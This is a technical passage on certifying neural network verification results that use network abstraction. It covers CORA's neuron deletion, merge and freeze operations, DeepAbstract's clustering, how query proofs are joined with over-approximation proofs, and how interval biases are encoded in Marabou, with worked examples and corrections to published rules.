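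In the PICID experiments on ACAS Xu, NeuralSAT gave more UNSAT answers than PICID and gave them faster, but the checker accepted proofs for only 58 of its 135 answers. NeuralSAT produced no proof for 55, and the checker ran out of time or memory on the other 22. On queries that all the tools solved, checking a NeuralSAT proof took about six times as long as checking a proof from PICID run without parallel solving.

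ACAS Xu is an unusual test for NeuralSAT's format, though. Duong and colleagues left it out of their evaluation because its networks have so few inputs that verifiers can solve the queries without splitting on neurons. ACAS Xu was also the only benchmark on which Isac, Refaeli and colleagues could generate NeuralSAT proofs.

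## How can a proof show that a smaller network covers the original?

When the verifier works on an abstract network $\hat f$, its query proof must be paired with an over-approximation proof. The contents of the over-approximation proof depend on how the tool shrank the network.

Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, use an example small enough to compare the methods by hand. It has one input, two hidden neurons and one output:

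$$v_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(10x), \qquad v_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad y = 3v_1 + 4v_2.$$

For $x$ between 20 and 21, both neurons are active and $y = 34x$, so the output lies between 680 and 714. The query is whether $y$ can exceed 800, and the correct answer is UNSAT.

### Neuron merging in CORA

CORA's method comes from Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*. It computes bounds $[l_i, u_i]$ on the output of each neuron $i$ in a layer $k$, then collects neurons into "merge buckets". A bucket contains neurons whose whole interval lies within a tolerance $\delta$ of a common value $c$:

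$$\mathcal B = \{\, i : [l_i, u_i] \subseteq [c - \delta,\, c + \delta] \,\}.$$

CORA can use 0 and 1 as the common values for sigmoid neurons, because many of these neurons output almost exactly 0 or 1. It can use 0 for ReLU neurons. It can also use the midpoints of the neurons' intervals, which suits image networks because neighbouring pixels often have similar values.

CORA then deletes the neurons in $\mathcal B$. Write $\bar{\mathcal B}$ for the neurons it keeps in layer $k$, and $\mathcal I_k$ for the list of bounds. The new weights, biases and intervals are

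$$\begin{aligned}
\widehat W_k &= W_{k(\bar{\mathcal B},\cdot)}, & \hat b_k &= b_{k(\bar{\mathcal B})}, \\
\widehat W_{k+1} &= W_{k+1(\cdot,\bar{\mathcal B})}, & \hat b_{k+1} &= b_{k+1}, \\
\widehat{\mathcal I}_{k+1} &= W_{k+1(\cdot,\mathcal B)}\,\mathcal I_{k(\mathcal B)}.
\end{aligned}$$

The subscript $(\bar{\mathcal B},\cdot)$ selects the rows of the kept neurons, and $(\cdot,\bar{\mathcal B})$ selects their columns. So layer $k$ loses the rows that computed the deleted neurons, and layer $k+1$ loses the columns that used them. The interval $\sum_{i \in \mathcal B} w_{ji}[l_i, u_i]$ replaces the deleted neurons' contribution to each neuron $j$ in layer $k+1$.

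In the example, $v_2$ lies in $[20, 21]$ and has an outgoing weight of 4. Deleting it gives

$$\hat f(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(10x) + [80, 84].$$

At $x = 20$ this allows outputs from 680 to 684, and the original produces 680. At $x = 21$ it allows 710 to 714, and the original produces 714. The abstract network never exceeds 714, so its query is UNSAT too.

For a network with several layers, Elboher and colleagues define the output set by

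$$\widehat{\mathcal H}_0 = \{x\}, \qquad \widehat{\mathcal H}_k = \phi_k\big(\widehat W_k \widehat{\mathcal H}_{k-1} \oplus \hat b_k \oplus \widehat{\mathcal I}_k\big), \qquad \hat f(x) = \widehat{\mathcal H}_L,$$

where $\oplus$ adds every element of one set to every element of another. The interval $\widehat{\mathcal I}_k$ is $[0, 0]$ wherever CORA removed nothing from the layer before.

"Merging" is a slightly misleading name for this operation. Ladner and Althoff describe a single neuron with the constant value $c$ replacing the whole bucket, but $c$ does not appear in the formulas. The interval added to neuron $j$ has width $\sum_{i \in \mathcal B} |w_{ji}|(u_i - l_i)$, which depends on how narrow each deleted neuron's bounds are, not on how close the neurons are to one another. Any choice of buckets gives a network that covers $f$, as long as the bounds are correct, but the choice affects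 how accurate $\hat f$ is.

### A direct proof of coverage

To run $\hat f$ on an input $x$, we pick one number from each neuron's bias interval and then compute the layers as usual. The set $\hat f(x)$ consists of the outputs of all such runs. To prove that $\hat f$ covers $f$, it is enough to show that for every $x$ in $P$, some run of $\hat f$ gives the kept neurons the same values as in $f$.

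The proof goes layer by layer. Both networks start from the same $x$. Suppose the kept neurons in layer $k-1$ already have the same values $h_i$ as in $f$. In $f$, a kept neuron $j$ in layer $k$ receives

$$\sum_{i \text{ kept}} w_{ji} h_i \;+\; \sum_{i \text{ deleted}} w_{ji} h_i \;+\; b_j.$$

The abstract network computes the first sum and adds $b_j$. The second sum lies in neuron $j$'s bias interval, because each deleted neuron's value $h_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$. If the run uses that sum as the number from the interval, neuron $j$ receives the same total as in $f$ and outputs the same value. CORA never deletes output neurons, so the run outputs $f(x)$, and therefore $f(x) \in \hat f(x)$. In the example, the run that matches $f$ at $x = 20.5$ uses $4 \cdot 20.5 = 82$ from the interval $[80, 84]$.

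This argument works only if the kept weights and biases are exact copies and the bounds on the deleted neurons hold when $f$ runs on inputs from $P$. It uses no special property of ReLU, so it also works for sigmoid, tanh and any other activation function that acts on each neuron separately.

A checker could follow the same argument, given $f$, $P$, $\hat f$ and a list of deleted neurons. It would compute bounds for $f$ by interval bound propagation, compare the kept weights and biases with the originals, and confirm that each bias interval in $\hat f$ contains the interval it calculated. An interval that is wider than necessary doesn't invalidate the proof, since it only adds runs to $\hat f$.

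The over-approximation proof does not depend on the unsafe set $Q$, so the same proof works for any safety property on $P$. It also works on any subset of $P$, which Ladner and Althoff use to keep one reduced network while a verifier splits the input set into smaller pieces.

### The chain of containments

Elboher and colleagues take a different route. They treat $\hat f$ as the last in a series of networks $\hat f_0, \hat f_1, \dots, \hat f_L$, each of which allows everything the previous one allows. Their proof system has four rules:

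| Rule | Assumes | Concludes | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| triv-abs | $\hat f_0$ is $f$ with the interval $[0,0]$ added to every bias | $f(x) \in \hat f_0(x)$ for every input $x$ | Compares the weights and biases and confirms that the intervals are zero |
| base-abs | A box contains $P$, and $\hat f_1$ uses that box for its input bounds | $\hat f_0(x) \subseteq \hat f_1(x)$ for every $x \in P$ | Confirms that the box contains $P$ |
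| l$_k$-abs | CORA's formulas turn $\hat f_k$ into $\hat f_{k+1}$ for some bucket $\mathcal B$ in layer $k$ | $\hat f_k(x) \subseteq \hat f_{k+1}(x)$ for every $x \in P$ | Deletes the rows and columns itself and recomputes the interval $W_{k+1(\cdot,\mathcal B)}\,\mathcal I_{k(\mathcal B)}$ |
| CORA-L | The conclusions of the other three rules, covering all $L$ layers | If the query on $\hat f$ is UNSAT, so is the query on $f$ | Confirms that each network in the chain is the starting point of the next step |

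The conclusion of CORA-L follows because containment is transitive. If $f(x)$ is in $\hat f_0(x)$ and each output set in the chain is contained in the next, then $f(x)$ is in $\hat f(x)$, so $\hat f$ over-approximates $f$.

The checker receives the query on $f$ and the final network $\hat f$, and rebuilds the networks in between without having to choose which neurons to merge. Elboher and colleagues suggest that the checker could use arbitrary-precision arithmetic, since reliability matters more here than speed.

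Anyone implementing the printed rules has to settle some details. For instance, the l$_k$-abs rule starts at $k = 2$, but the paper's example applies it to the first hidden layer. More seriously, the rule lists CORA's equations but omits the condition that the bounds in $\mathcal I_k$ are correct, even though the proposition behind the rule includes it.

If a faulty tool gives $v_2$ the bounds $[0, 0]$ in the running example, the added interval is $4 \cdot [0, 0] = [0, 0]$ and $\hat f(x) = 30x$. At $x = 21$ this network produces 630, but the original produces 714, so $\hat f$ does not cover $f$ even though every equation in the rule holds. A checker therefore has to verify the bounds as well as the equations.

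### Which bounds each argument needs

The direct argument only requires bounds that are valid for $f$. A step in the chain compares two abstract networks and requires bounds that are valid for the one it starts from. This can be a stricter requirement, because a neuron may take more values in an abstract network than in $f$.

Take an input $x$ between 0 and 1 and a network with two hidden layers:

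$$a_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad a_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad c = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 - a_2 + 1), \qquad y = c.$$

Since $a_1$ and $a_2$ are always equal, $c$ and $y$ are always 1. Deleting $a_2$, whose bounds are $[0, 1]$, adds the interval $[-1, 0]$ to the input of $c$. In this abstract network, $c$ can take any value from $x$ to $x + 1$.

If we now delete $c$ as well, using the bounds $[1, 1]$, which are correct for $f$, the new network outputs exactly 1. It covers $f$ by the direct argument. But the step from the previous abstract network fails, because that network's output can be anything from $x$ to $x + 1$, while the new one's can only be 1. For the step to be valid, the bounds on $c$ would have to be $[0, 2]$.

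Interval bound propagation avoids this problem. On $f$, it ignores the connection between $a_1$ and $a_2$, so it already gives $c$ the bounds $[0, 2]$. In general, it produces the same bounds for the kept neurons in $f$ and in $\hat f$, because CORA replaces a deleted neuron with the same interval that interval bound propagation would have used for it. The bounds computed on $f$ are therefore valid for every network in the chain. Elboher and colleagues use only these interval bounds, so both arguments rely on the same bounds.

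CORA can also compute tighter bounds for the next merge by sending a zonotope through the layers it has already reduced, enclosing the result in a box, and pushing that box through one more layer. These bounds are valid for both the partly reduced network and $f$, so they satisfy both arguments. However, they may be too tight for a checker to confirm with intervals alone. The checker would then reject a network that does cover $f$, unless it repeated the zonotope computation or received separate evidence for each bound, such as the vectors that Marabou stores for tightened bounds.

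A chain can also use bounds that are valid only for $f$ if it works backwards from the last hidden layer. Deleting neurons in one layer does not change the values in earlier layers, so each layer still has its original values when the chain reaches it. In the example, deleting $c$ first with the bounds $[1, 1]$ leaves the output at 1, and deleting $a_2$ afterwards does not change it. With the same bounds, CORA's formulas give the same final network in either order, so a checker can go backwards even if CORA went forwards.

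### Merging neurons by their effect on the output

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, avoid intervals altogether. They assume that the network has a single output and that an output is unsafe if it exceeds some threshold $c$. Many queries with several outputs can be put in this form by adding a few neurons. The abstract network then only has to produce a value at least as large as the original's:

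$$\hat f(x) \ge f(x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

If $\hat f(x)$ never exceeds $c$, neither does $f(x)$. This fits the definition of over-approximation if we take $\hat f$ to represent every output up to the value it computes.

The idea is to increase neurons that push the output up and decrease neurons that push it down. Since a neuron may do both through different connections, the method first splits it into copies. All copies have the same incoming weights, but they divide the outgoing connections between them. Each copy gets two labels:

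- It is "pos" if its outgoing weights are positive and "neg" if they are negative.
- It is "inc" if increasing its value increases the network's output, and "dec" if decreasing its value does.

The labelling starts at the output, which is inc, and works backwards. A pos copy connects only to neurons that share its inc or dec label, and a neg copy only to neurons with the opposite label. Splitting does not change what the network computes, but it can make the network up to four times as large, so the 300 hidden neurons of an ACAS Xu network can become up to 1,200 before any merging starts.

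Two neurons $j$ and $k$ in the same layer can merge if both their labels match. For inc neurons, the merged neuron $t$ has weights

$$\hat w_{pt} = \max(w_{pj}, w_{pk}), \qquad \hat w_{tq} = w_{jq} + w_{kq},$$

where $p$ is any neuron in the layer before and $q$ any neuron in the layer after. For dec neurons, the minimum replaces the maximum.

The paper omits the proof that this covers the original, but the main step is short. If all values $h_p$ in the previous layer are non-negative, then $\sum_p \max(w_{pj}, w_{pk})\,h_p$ is at least as large as the weighted sum for either neuron, and ReLU preserves the order. So $v_t$ is at least as large as both $v_j$ and $v_k$. For pos neurons, what neuron $q$ receives changes by

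$$w_{jq}(v_t - v_j) + w_{kq}(v_t - v_k) \ge 0.$$

Every neuron $q$ that these two connect to is labeled inc, so the output cannot fall. The other three combinations of labels work the same way with some signs reversed.

In the running example, both neurons are pos and inc. Merging them gives an incoming weight of $\max(10, 1) = 10$ and an outgoing weight of $3 + 4 = 7$, so $\hat f(x) = 70x$. The merged network's output lies between 1,400 and 1,470, far above the true range of 680 to 714. The query with threshold 800 is now SAT, but the counterexample is spurious.

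Cohen and colleagues try to rule out such counterexamples by raising the threshold. The abstract output is at least 1,400 and the original output is at most 714, so they differ by at least 686. They therefore raise the threshold from 800 to 1,486, and the abstract query becomes UNSAT. A certificate for this answer would need a lower bound on $\hat f$ and an upper bound on $f$. But the upper bound of 714, which is below 800, already proves that the original is safe. The same holds whenever their method raises the threshold and gets UNSAT. If $l$ is the lower bound on $\hat f$ and $u$ the upper bound on $f$, the new threshold is $c + l - u$. The abstract output is never below $l$, so the query can be UNSAT only if $l \le c + l - u$, which means $u \le c$. A certificate could contain the bound on $f$ and leave out the abstract network.

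#### Negative inputs and other sign problems

Merging with the maximum weight can fail if the values in the previous layer are negative. This can happen when that layer is the network's input, since ReLU outputs are never negative. If the incoming weights in the example were $-10$ and $-1$, then for $x = -1$ the two neurons would output 10 and 1, giving $y = 3 \cdot 10 + 4 \cdot 1 = 34$. The merged neuron would have weight $\max(-10, -1) = -1$ and output 1, so the abstract network would produce only 7.

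*Towards Global Neural Network Abstractions with Locally-Exact Reconstruction* (2022) makes the same assumption about non-negative values for its abstraction and describes two remedies. One is to add a ReLU layer in front of the network, which works because any number $x$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. This layer may add too many neurons if the network has many inputs. The other remedy is to rescale the inputs so they are never negative, if they have known bounds.

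A merged network can also fail to cover the original when the merged neuron has interval weights. *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Afzal, 2020) gives an example in which the original network outputs 2 for the input 1, but an abstract network built by taking only the range of the merged weights outputs 1. The outgoing weight also has to double because one neuron has replaced two.

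*Abstract Neural Networks* (2020) proves that, even with correct scaling, the method can fail for activation functions that take both positive and negative values. Suppose a network has the outputs $\tanh(-v)$ and $\tanh(v)$, which have opposite signs at $v = 1$. Merging the two hidden neurons into one makes both outputs non-negative multiples of the same number, so they can no longer have opposite signs. CORA's deletion avoids this problem because it never makes two neurons share a value.

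#### What the certificate would contain

A certificate for merging by maximum and minimum would include the split network, the labels, and the groups of merged neurons. The checker would confirm that each copy of a neuron has the original's incoming weights and that the copies' outgoing weights add up to the original's. It would check each label against the labels in the next layer, confirm that no group mixes labels or layers, and recompute the merged weights. It would also have to confirm that the inputs in $P$ are non-negative.

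The certificate must also record the order of the merges. Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022) show in *Abstraction and Refinement* that the order can change the abstract weights when neighbouring layers both contain merges. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz state that the grouping alone determines these weights, which is true for merges within one layer. Suppose neuron 1 connects only to neuron 3, neuron 2 connects only to neuron 4, both weights are 1, and all four neurons are inc. Merging neurons 1 and 2 first gives connections of weight 1 to both 3 and 4, and merging 3 and 4 then keeps the maximum, 1. Merging neurons 3 and 4 first gives neurons 1 and 2 each a connection of weight 1 to the merged neuron, and merging 1 and 2 then adds these weights to give 2. Both networks cover the original, but a checker that recomputed the weights in the wrong order would reject a correct certificate.

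In return, this method needs no bounds on hidden neurons. The proof also holds for all non-negative inputs rather than only those in $P$.

### Freezing a neuron at one of its bounds

Liu and colleagues use a similar merge operation but need only the inc and dec labels, so splitting at most doubles the network. They treat biases like incoming weights, taking the maximum for inc neurons and the minimum for dec neurons.

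They introduce a second operation, called freeze, which replaces an inc neuron with its upper bound or a dec neuron with its lower bound. The neuron is then constant, so the tool can multiply its value by its outgoing weights, add the results to the next layer's biases, and delete the neuron.

In the running example, freezing $v_2$ at its upper bound of 21 gives

$$\hat f(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(10x) + 4 \cdot 21 = 30x + 84.$$

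This is the upper end of the set that CORA's abstract network allows. Its maximum on $P$ is 714, so the query is UNSAT, whereas merging gave a spurious counterexample. Freezing is more accurate here because $v_2$ varies little on $P$, while merging gives it a weight ten times too large. For a neuron with very wide bounds, merging may be better. Liu and colleagues' tool estimates the loss from each option and picks the one with the smaller loss.

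Freezing depends on bounds, so it raises the same question as CORA's chain. The simplest proof of a freeze step requires bounds that are valid for the network just before that step. Recomputing bounds after every change would be slow, so Liu and colleagues compute them once, on the original network (after splitting), and show that this is enough. Their proof reorders the steps without changing the final network. It puts all the freeze steps first, working backwards from the last hidden layer, so each neuron still has its original range of values when it is frozen. The merge steps follow in their original order and need no bounds.

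A certificate would therefore contain the labels, a list of freeze and merge steps, and one set of bounds valid for the original network. The checker could recompute the bounds by interval bound propagation, but if the tool used a more precise method, the certificate would again need evidence for the tighter bounds. The checker could then apply the steps in the rearranged order and compare the result with $\hat f$.

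After a spurious counterexample, the tool refines the network by undoing some of its abstraction steps, but undoing them in an arbitrary order can produce a network that no longer covers $f$. Liu and colleagues keep a graph of which steps depend on which, and undo a step only if no remaining step depends on it. The certificate only has to justify the steps that remain in the final network, so it doesn't need the refinement history.

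### Similar neurons in DeepAbstract

*DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) merges neurons that behave alike on a sample of inputs. The method runs the network on the sample, records each neuron's outputs, and uses k-means clustering to group neurons in the same layer that have similar outputs. Each group keeps one representative neuron, whose incoming weights stay the same and whose new outgoing weights are the sums of the group's outgoing weights.

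If the neurons in each group have identical values on every input in the sample, the smaller network gives the same outputs as the original network $f$ on those inputs. But it also returns a single output for every other input in $P$, with no interval that could contain $f$'s output if the two differ, so it does not cover $f$.

To transfer results back to the original, Ashok and colleagues add an error bound based on the distance between each neuron and its representative. They measure this distance on the sample too, which is not enough for a guarantee. Take the network

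$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1), \qquad y = a - b,$$

with 0 and 1 as the sample. Both neurons output 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$, so their distance on the sample is zero. Merging them gives an outgoing weight of $1 - 1 = 0$, and the smaller network always outputs 0. At $x = 0.5$, however, the original outputs 0.5. Ashok and colleagues also state a theorem for transferring bounds from DeepPoly, a verifier that propagates bounds through the layers. For inputs within 0.5 of 0, the theorem's formula gives the output bounds $[0, 0]$, which miss this value.

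An over-approximation proof would need a bound on the difference between each deleted neuron and its representative over all of $P$. Write $h_i$ for the deleted neuron's value and $h_r$ for the representative's. The deleted neuron contributes

$$w_{ji} h_i = w_{ji} h_r + w_{ji}(h_i - h_r)$$

to neuron $j$ in the next layer. DeepAbstract's summed weights account for the first term. If the tool adds an interval containing every possible value of the second term to neuron $j$'s bias, the direct argument for CORA applies here as well.

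The checker can bound the difference from the weights. Two ReLU neurons' outputs never differ by more than their inputs do. In the example with $a$ and $b$, the inputs differ by $x - (2x - 1) = 1 - x$, which lies between 0 and 1 for $x$ in $[0, 1]$. Since $b$ never exceeds $a$ on this range, the error in $y$ is also between 0 and 1. Adding this interval gives an abstract network that covers the original and allows outputs from 0 to 1.

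With such a bound, merging similar neurons can be more accurate than deleting them. The neurons $a_1$ and $a_2$ in the earlier example have identical weights, so their difference is 0 and merging them loses no accuracy. CORA must add an interval of width 1 when it deletes $a_2$, because its bounds do not include the fact that the two neurons are always equal.

Ashok and colleagues tested the transfer of results on a network with six hidden layers of 300 neurons, trained to recognise handwritten digits. DeepPoly proved the original robust to small changes for 197 of 200 images. After DeepAbstract removed 14.7% of the neurons, their method transferred the results for 195 images to the original, though the error bounds still came from the sample. When DeepAbstract removed 19.4%, DeepPoly proved the smaller network robust for 196 images, but the error bounds were too large for any of those results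 to transfer.

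## What joins the two proofs, and what must match?

The query proof establishes that $\hat f$ is safe, and the over-approximation proof establishes that $\hat f$ covers $f$. Elboher and colleagues join them with one rule, in which the statements above the line imply the statement below it:

$$\frac{\mathrm{unsat}\langle \hat f, P, Q\rangle \Rightarrow \mathrm{unsat}\langle f, P, Q\rangle \qquad\quad \mathrm{unsat}\langle \hat f, P, Q\rangle}{\mathrm{unsat}\langle f, P, Q\rangle}$$

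Modus ponens joins the two proofs. From "if A, then B" and "A", a checker can conclude "B" in one step. A must be the same statement in both proofs, which is hard to ensure because they come from different tools. CORA builds the abstract network and Marabou verifies it, and each represents networks and sets in its own way.

### Implication and containment

The implication in the rule concerns a single $P$ and a single $Q$. It is false only if $\hat f$ is safe and $f$ is not, so it can hold for an $\hat f$ that has little to do with $f$. For instance, if every output of $\hat f$ is unsafe, the implication is true but useless, because $\hat f$ will never pass verification. If $f$ is safe, the implication is true for any $\hat f$, though proving it might then amount to proving that $f$ is safe, which was the original problem.

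Ladner and Althoff state the goal of CORA's reduction as an implication of this kind, for one input set and one unsafe set. Their construction ensures that $f(x) \in \hat f(x)$ for every $x \in P$. This containment is stronger than the stated goal because it gives the implication for every $Q$.

The converse is nearly true. Suppose the implication holds for every $Q$, and choose $Q$ to be all the outputs that $\hat f$ cannot produce on $P$. Then $\hat f$ is safe for this $Q$, so $f$ must be too. Every output of $f$ on $P$ is therefore one that $\hat f$ can produce somewhere on $P$, which means $f(P) \subseteq \hat f(P)$.

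This containment of ranges is weaker than containment at each input. For example, if $f(x) = x$ and $\hat f(x) = 1 - x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, both produce exactly the outputs from 0 to 1, so a safety proof for $\hat f$ on the whole interval carries over to $f$. But if a verifier splits the interval and considers only inputs from 0 to 0.5, $\hat f$ never goes below 0.5 there, while $f$ outputs 0 at $x = 0$. A proof that $\hat f$ stays above 0.25 on this half therefore does not carry over to $f$.

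The difference matters when a reduced network is reused on part of its input set. Ladner and Althoff prove soundness by comparing the sets of values at each layer for the whole input set, which appears to give containment of ranges. Reuse on subsets requires containment at each input, which the direct argument in the previous section proves.

One over-approximation proof can then serve many query proofs. For example, a digit classifier can confuse a digit with any of nine others. For one of its benchmarks, *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* divides each robustness query into nine, one per wrong digit, which gives 189 queries. With an abstract network that covers $f$ on the image's input set, a robustness claim for one image would need nine query proofs but only one over-approximation proof. All nine are necessary because each rules out a different wrong digit.

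Ladner and Althoff also suggest reusing a reduced network over time. In their example, a network has to keep a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, at a fixed altitude. Once the drone's state has almost stopped changing, they slightly enlarge the set of states it may be in and reduce the network for the enlarged set. The reduced network remains valid at every later time step whose possible states stay inside that set. A certificate for such a step would have to include a proof that the step's possible states are inside the enlarged set.

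Containments from different tools chain the way the steps of CORA's proof do. If they hold on different input sets, the final network is guaranteed to cover $f$ only on inputs in all of those sets.

However, chaining abstraction steps makes spurious counterexamples more likely. In the previous section's running example, the largest output was 714 and the threshold was 800. If each step raises the largest output by 50, the first gives 764, which is still safe, but the second gives 814 and the query becomes SAT. Abstraction therefore loses completeness, because even a complete verifier may settle the query on $\hat f$ without settling the one on $f$.

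### What goes wrong when something differs

The running example also shows how two valid proofs can combine into a false claim. The original network is $y = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(10x) + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for $x$ between 20 and 21, and CORA's abstract network is $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(10x) + [80, 84]$. In each row of this table, the query proof and the over-approximation proof are both correct, but one detail differs between the two proofs or between the proofs and the claim.

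| What differs | Unsafe outputs in the claim | Largest output in the abstract query | Largest output of the real network |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f$: someone retrained the network after the abstraction, and the weight 4 is now 5 | 720 or more | 714 | 735 |
| $\hat f$: the query proof is for a version with the interval $[0, 0]$ | 700 or more | 630 | 714 |
| $P$: the query and the claim allow $x$ up to 22, but the abstraction only allowed 21 | 745 or more | 744 | 748 |
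| $Q$: the query only looked for outputs of 800 or more | 700 or more | 714 | 714 |
| Meaning of a set: the verifier replaced $[80, 84]$ with its midpoint, 82 | 713 or more | 712 | 714 |

In every row the verifier correctly returns UNSAT, and the real network is unsafe.

**The original network.** $f$ doesn't appear in the query proof, so the over-approximation proof is the only link to it. The $f$ in that proof has to be the network that people will use, rather than an earlier version or a faulty export. *TorchLean* (2026) removes one source of such errors by defining a network once in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. It uses that definition both to run the network and to compute its bounds, so there is no exported copy whose meaning could differ.

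Both proofs must be about the same abstract network $\hat f$. Each refinement produces a new $\hat f$, so a tool could easily pair proofs from different rounds. It is unsound to pair a refined network's query proof with a coarser network's over-approximation proof, because the refined network allows fewer outputs and no proof shows that it still covers $f$.

The query proof also refers to numbered variables, equations and bounds, so $\hat f$ isn't recognisable in it. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac et al., 2024) describes a preprocessor that rewrites the query before the search starts. It merges variables that are always equal, removes constants, and drops ReLU constraints for neurons whose phase is already certain. This changes the numbering, so Marabou keeps a map from old variables to new ones. If a proof starts from the rewritten query, the checker needs evidence that the rewriting lost no counterexamples.

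**The input set.** The two proofs can use different input sets, provided both contain the set in the final claim. The units must match. Ladner and Althoff always measure image perturbations on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, so a perturbation of 0.01 means 2.55 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. If the abstraction tool applied 0.01 to the larger scale, its bounds would cover a set 255 times too narrow in each direction. The order of the inputs must also match. CORA runs in MATLAB, which stores a matrix column by column, while most Python libraries store it row by row.

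The unsafe set $Q$ in the query proof must contain every output that is unsafe under the claim, and it may contain others. Cordeiro and colleagues use $Q$ for the safe outputs, so if a tool passed their $Q$ into the joining rule unchanged, UNSAT would mean that the network never gives a safe output.

**The meaning of a set of outputs.** The query on $\hat f$ has to be

$$\exists x \in P.\; \exists y \in \hat f(x).\; y \in Q.$$

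The query is SAT if even one value in $\hat f(x)$ is unsafe, because that value might be the real output. A verifier that tests only the midpoint, or that counts $\hat f(x)$ as unsafe only if all its values are, checks a different condition and can return UNSAT even when the real output is unsafe.

Both proofs also have to use the same numbers. Suppose the upper end of a bias interval should be exactly $-0.45$. Most programs use double-precision numbers, and the nearest one is about $10^{-17}$ lower. If the tool stores that number as the upper end, the interval is slightly too narrow, and a checker that calculates exactly would be right to reject it. The tool can avoid this by rounding the lower end down and the upper end up, since a wider interval still covers $f$. But the query proof must then use the rounded interval too.

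*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes certificates made of exact fractions, which a checker verifies in exact arithmetic. The certificates are meant to compose as a verifier refines its bounds. If both halves of a combined proof used fractions, the checker could test whether their numbers are equal without choosing a tolerance.

The simplest protection against all of these mismatches is to give the checker a single copy of $f$, $\hat f$, $P$ and $Q$. The checker would then build the verifier's constraints from $\hat f$, $P$ and $Q$ itself, and compare the same $\hat f$ with $f$. A reliable checker for the query proof alone is not enough. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues reimplemented Marabou's certificate check in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover, to prove the check correct. Their work gives good reason to believe that a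 given list of constraints is contradictory, but it doesn't establish that the list describes the right network.

### Giving Marabou an interval bias

Elboher and colleagues propose two ways to express CORA's interval biases in Marabou. Suppose neuron $j$ receives weighted inputs $\sum_i w_{ji} v_i$ and has a bias between $l_j$ and $u_j$.

The inequality encoding replaces the neuron's equation with a pair of inequalities:

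$$z_j \ge \sum_i w_{ji} v_i + l_j, \qquad z_j \le \sum_i w_{ji} v_i + u_j.$$

The extra-input encoding keeps the equation and adds a new input $p_j$ to the network:

$$z_j = \sum_i w_{ji} v_i + p_j, \qquad l_j \le p_j \le u_j.$$

The new input reaches neuron $j$ through a skip connection, which bypasses the layers in between and has weight 1. Ladner and Althoff suggest the same approach for exporting reduced networks, and expect most verifiers to be able to handle the result.

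Both encodings allow the same values of $z_j$. If $z_j$ satisfies the two inequalities, then $p_j = z_j - \sum_i w_{ji} v_i$ lies between $l_j$ and $u_j$, and any $p_j$ in that range gives a $z_j$ that satisfies both inequalities. Elboher and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between more inequalities and more variables.

The trade-off may disappear once Marabou has to write a proof. The Farkas vectors of Isac and colleagues combine equations, with bounds on individual variables, and have no separate place for inequalities. The standard way to turn an inequality into an equation is to add a slack variable that makes up the difference. One slack variable is enough for both inequalities here:

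$$z_j - \sum_i w_{ji} v_i - s_j = 0, \qquad l_j \le s_j \le u_j.$$

But this is the extra-input encoding with $s_j$ in place of $p_j$. Converting the two inequalities separately would give two equations and two slack variables per neuron, and each additional equation lengthens every Farkas vector in the proof.

Wu and colleagues note that Marabou's proof production works with only some of its features, so anyone implementing the inequality encoding would have to confirm that it supports inequalities. The extra-input encoding looks safer because it needs only equations and bounds.

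It does change the verifier's input, so the query proof is now about pairs $(x, p)$, where $x$ is in $P$ and $p$ lists the extra inputs. When the verifier returns a counterexample, the tool has to discard $p$ and run $f$ on $x$ alone. The checker also has to confirm that the constraints on $x$ are still those of $P$ and that each $p_j$ ranges over its full bias interval.

Every neuron needs its own extra input. Suppose two neurons both have the bias interval $[0, 1]$, and on some input the original network adds 0 to one and 1 to the other. If the two neurons shared an extra input, they would always receive equal amounts, so the encoding would exclude this behavior of the original network.

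In an ACAS Xu network, deleting neurons from one hidden layer could create as many as 50 interval biases in the next, each an extra input. These inputs may affect the search as well as the proof. In one of its parallel modes, Marabou by default splits the query on input ranges if there are at most ten inputs, and on neurons otherwise. ACAS Xu has five inputs, so six extra ones would be enough to change how Marabou splits the query.

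### The wrong interval in the published example

Elboher and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with four inputs, five hidden neurons and one output. CORA deletes the first three hidden neurons. Their bounds are $[0, 0]$, $[0, 0]$ and $[0.09, 0.11]$, and their outgoing weights are 1, 1 and $-5$. The interval for the output neuron's bias is therefore

$$1 \cdot [0, 0] + 1 \cdot [0, 0] - 5 \cdot [0.09, 0.11] = [-0.55, -0.45].$$

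The paper's example of an over-approximation proof uses this interval, but its Marabou encodings use $[-0.05, 0.45]$, which the paper gives as the range of the abstract network's *output*.

At the input $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ the original network outputs 0.2. The two remaining hidden neurons contribute 0.7 of this and the deleted neurons contribute $-0.5$. The printed inequalities still sum over all five hidden neurons, so there are four possible combinations of sum and interval:

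| Hidden neurons in the sum | Bias interval | Outputs allowed at $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ | Includes 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining two | $[-0.55, -0.45]$ | $[0.15, 0.25]$ | Yes |
| Remaining two | $[-0.05, 0.45]$ | $[0.65, 1.15]$ | No |
| All five | $[-0.55, -0.45]$ | $[-0.35, -0.25]$ | No |
| All five (as printed) | $[-0.05, 0.45]$ | $[0.15, 0.65]$ | Yes |

Taken literally, the printed version covers the original only because its interval happens to contain 0. It also keeps all the neurons that CORA was supposed to delete, so the verifier gains nothing. A programmer who removed the three neurons from the sum but copied the interval from the paper would get an encoding that excludes the true output.

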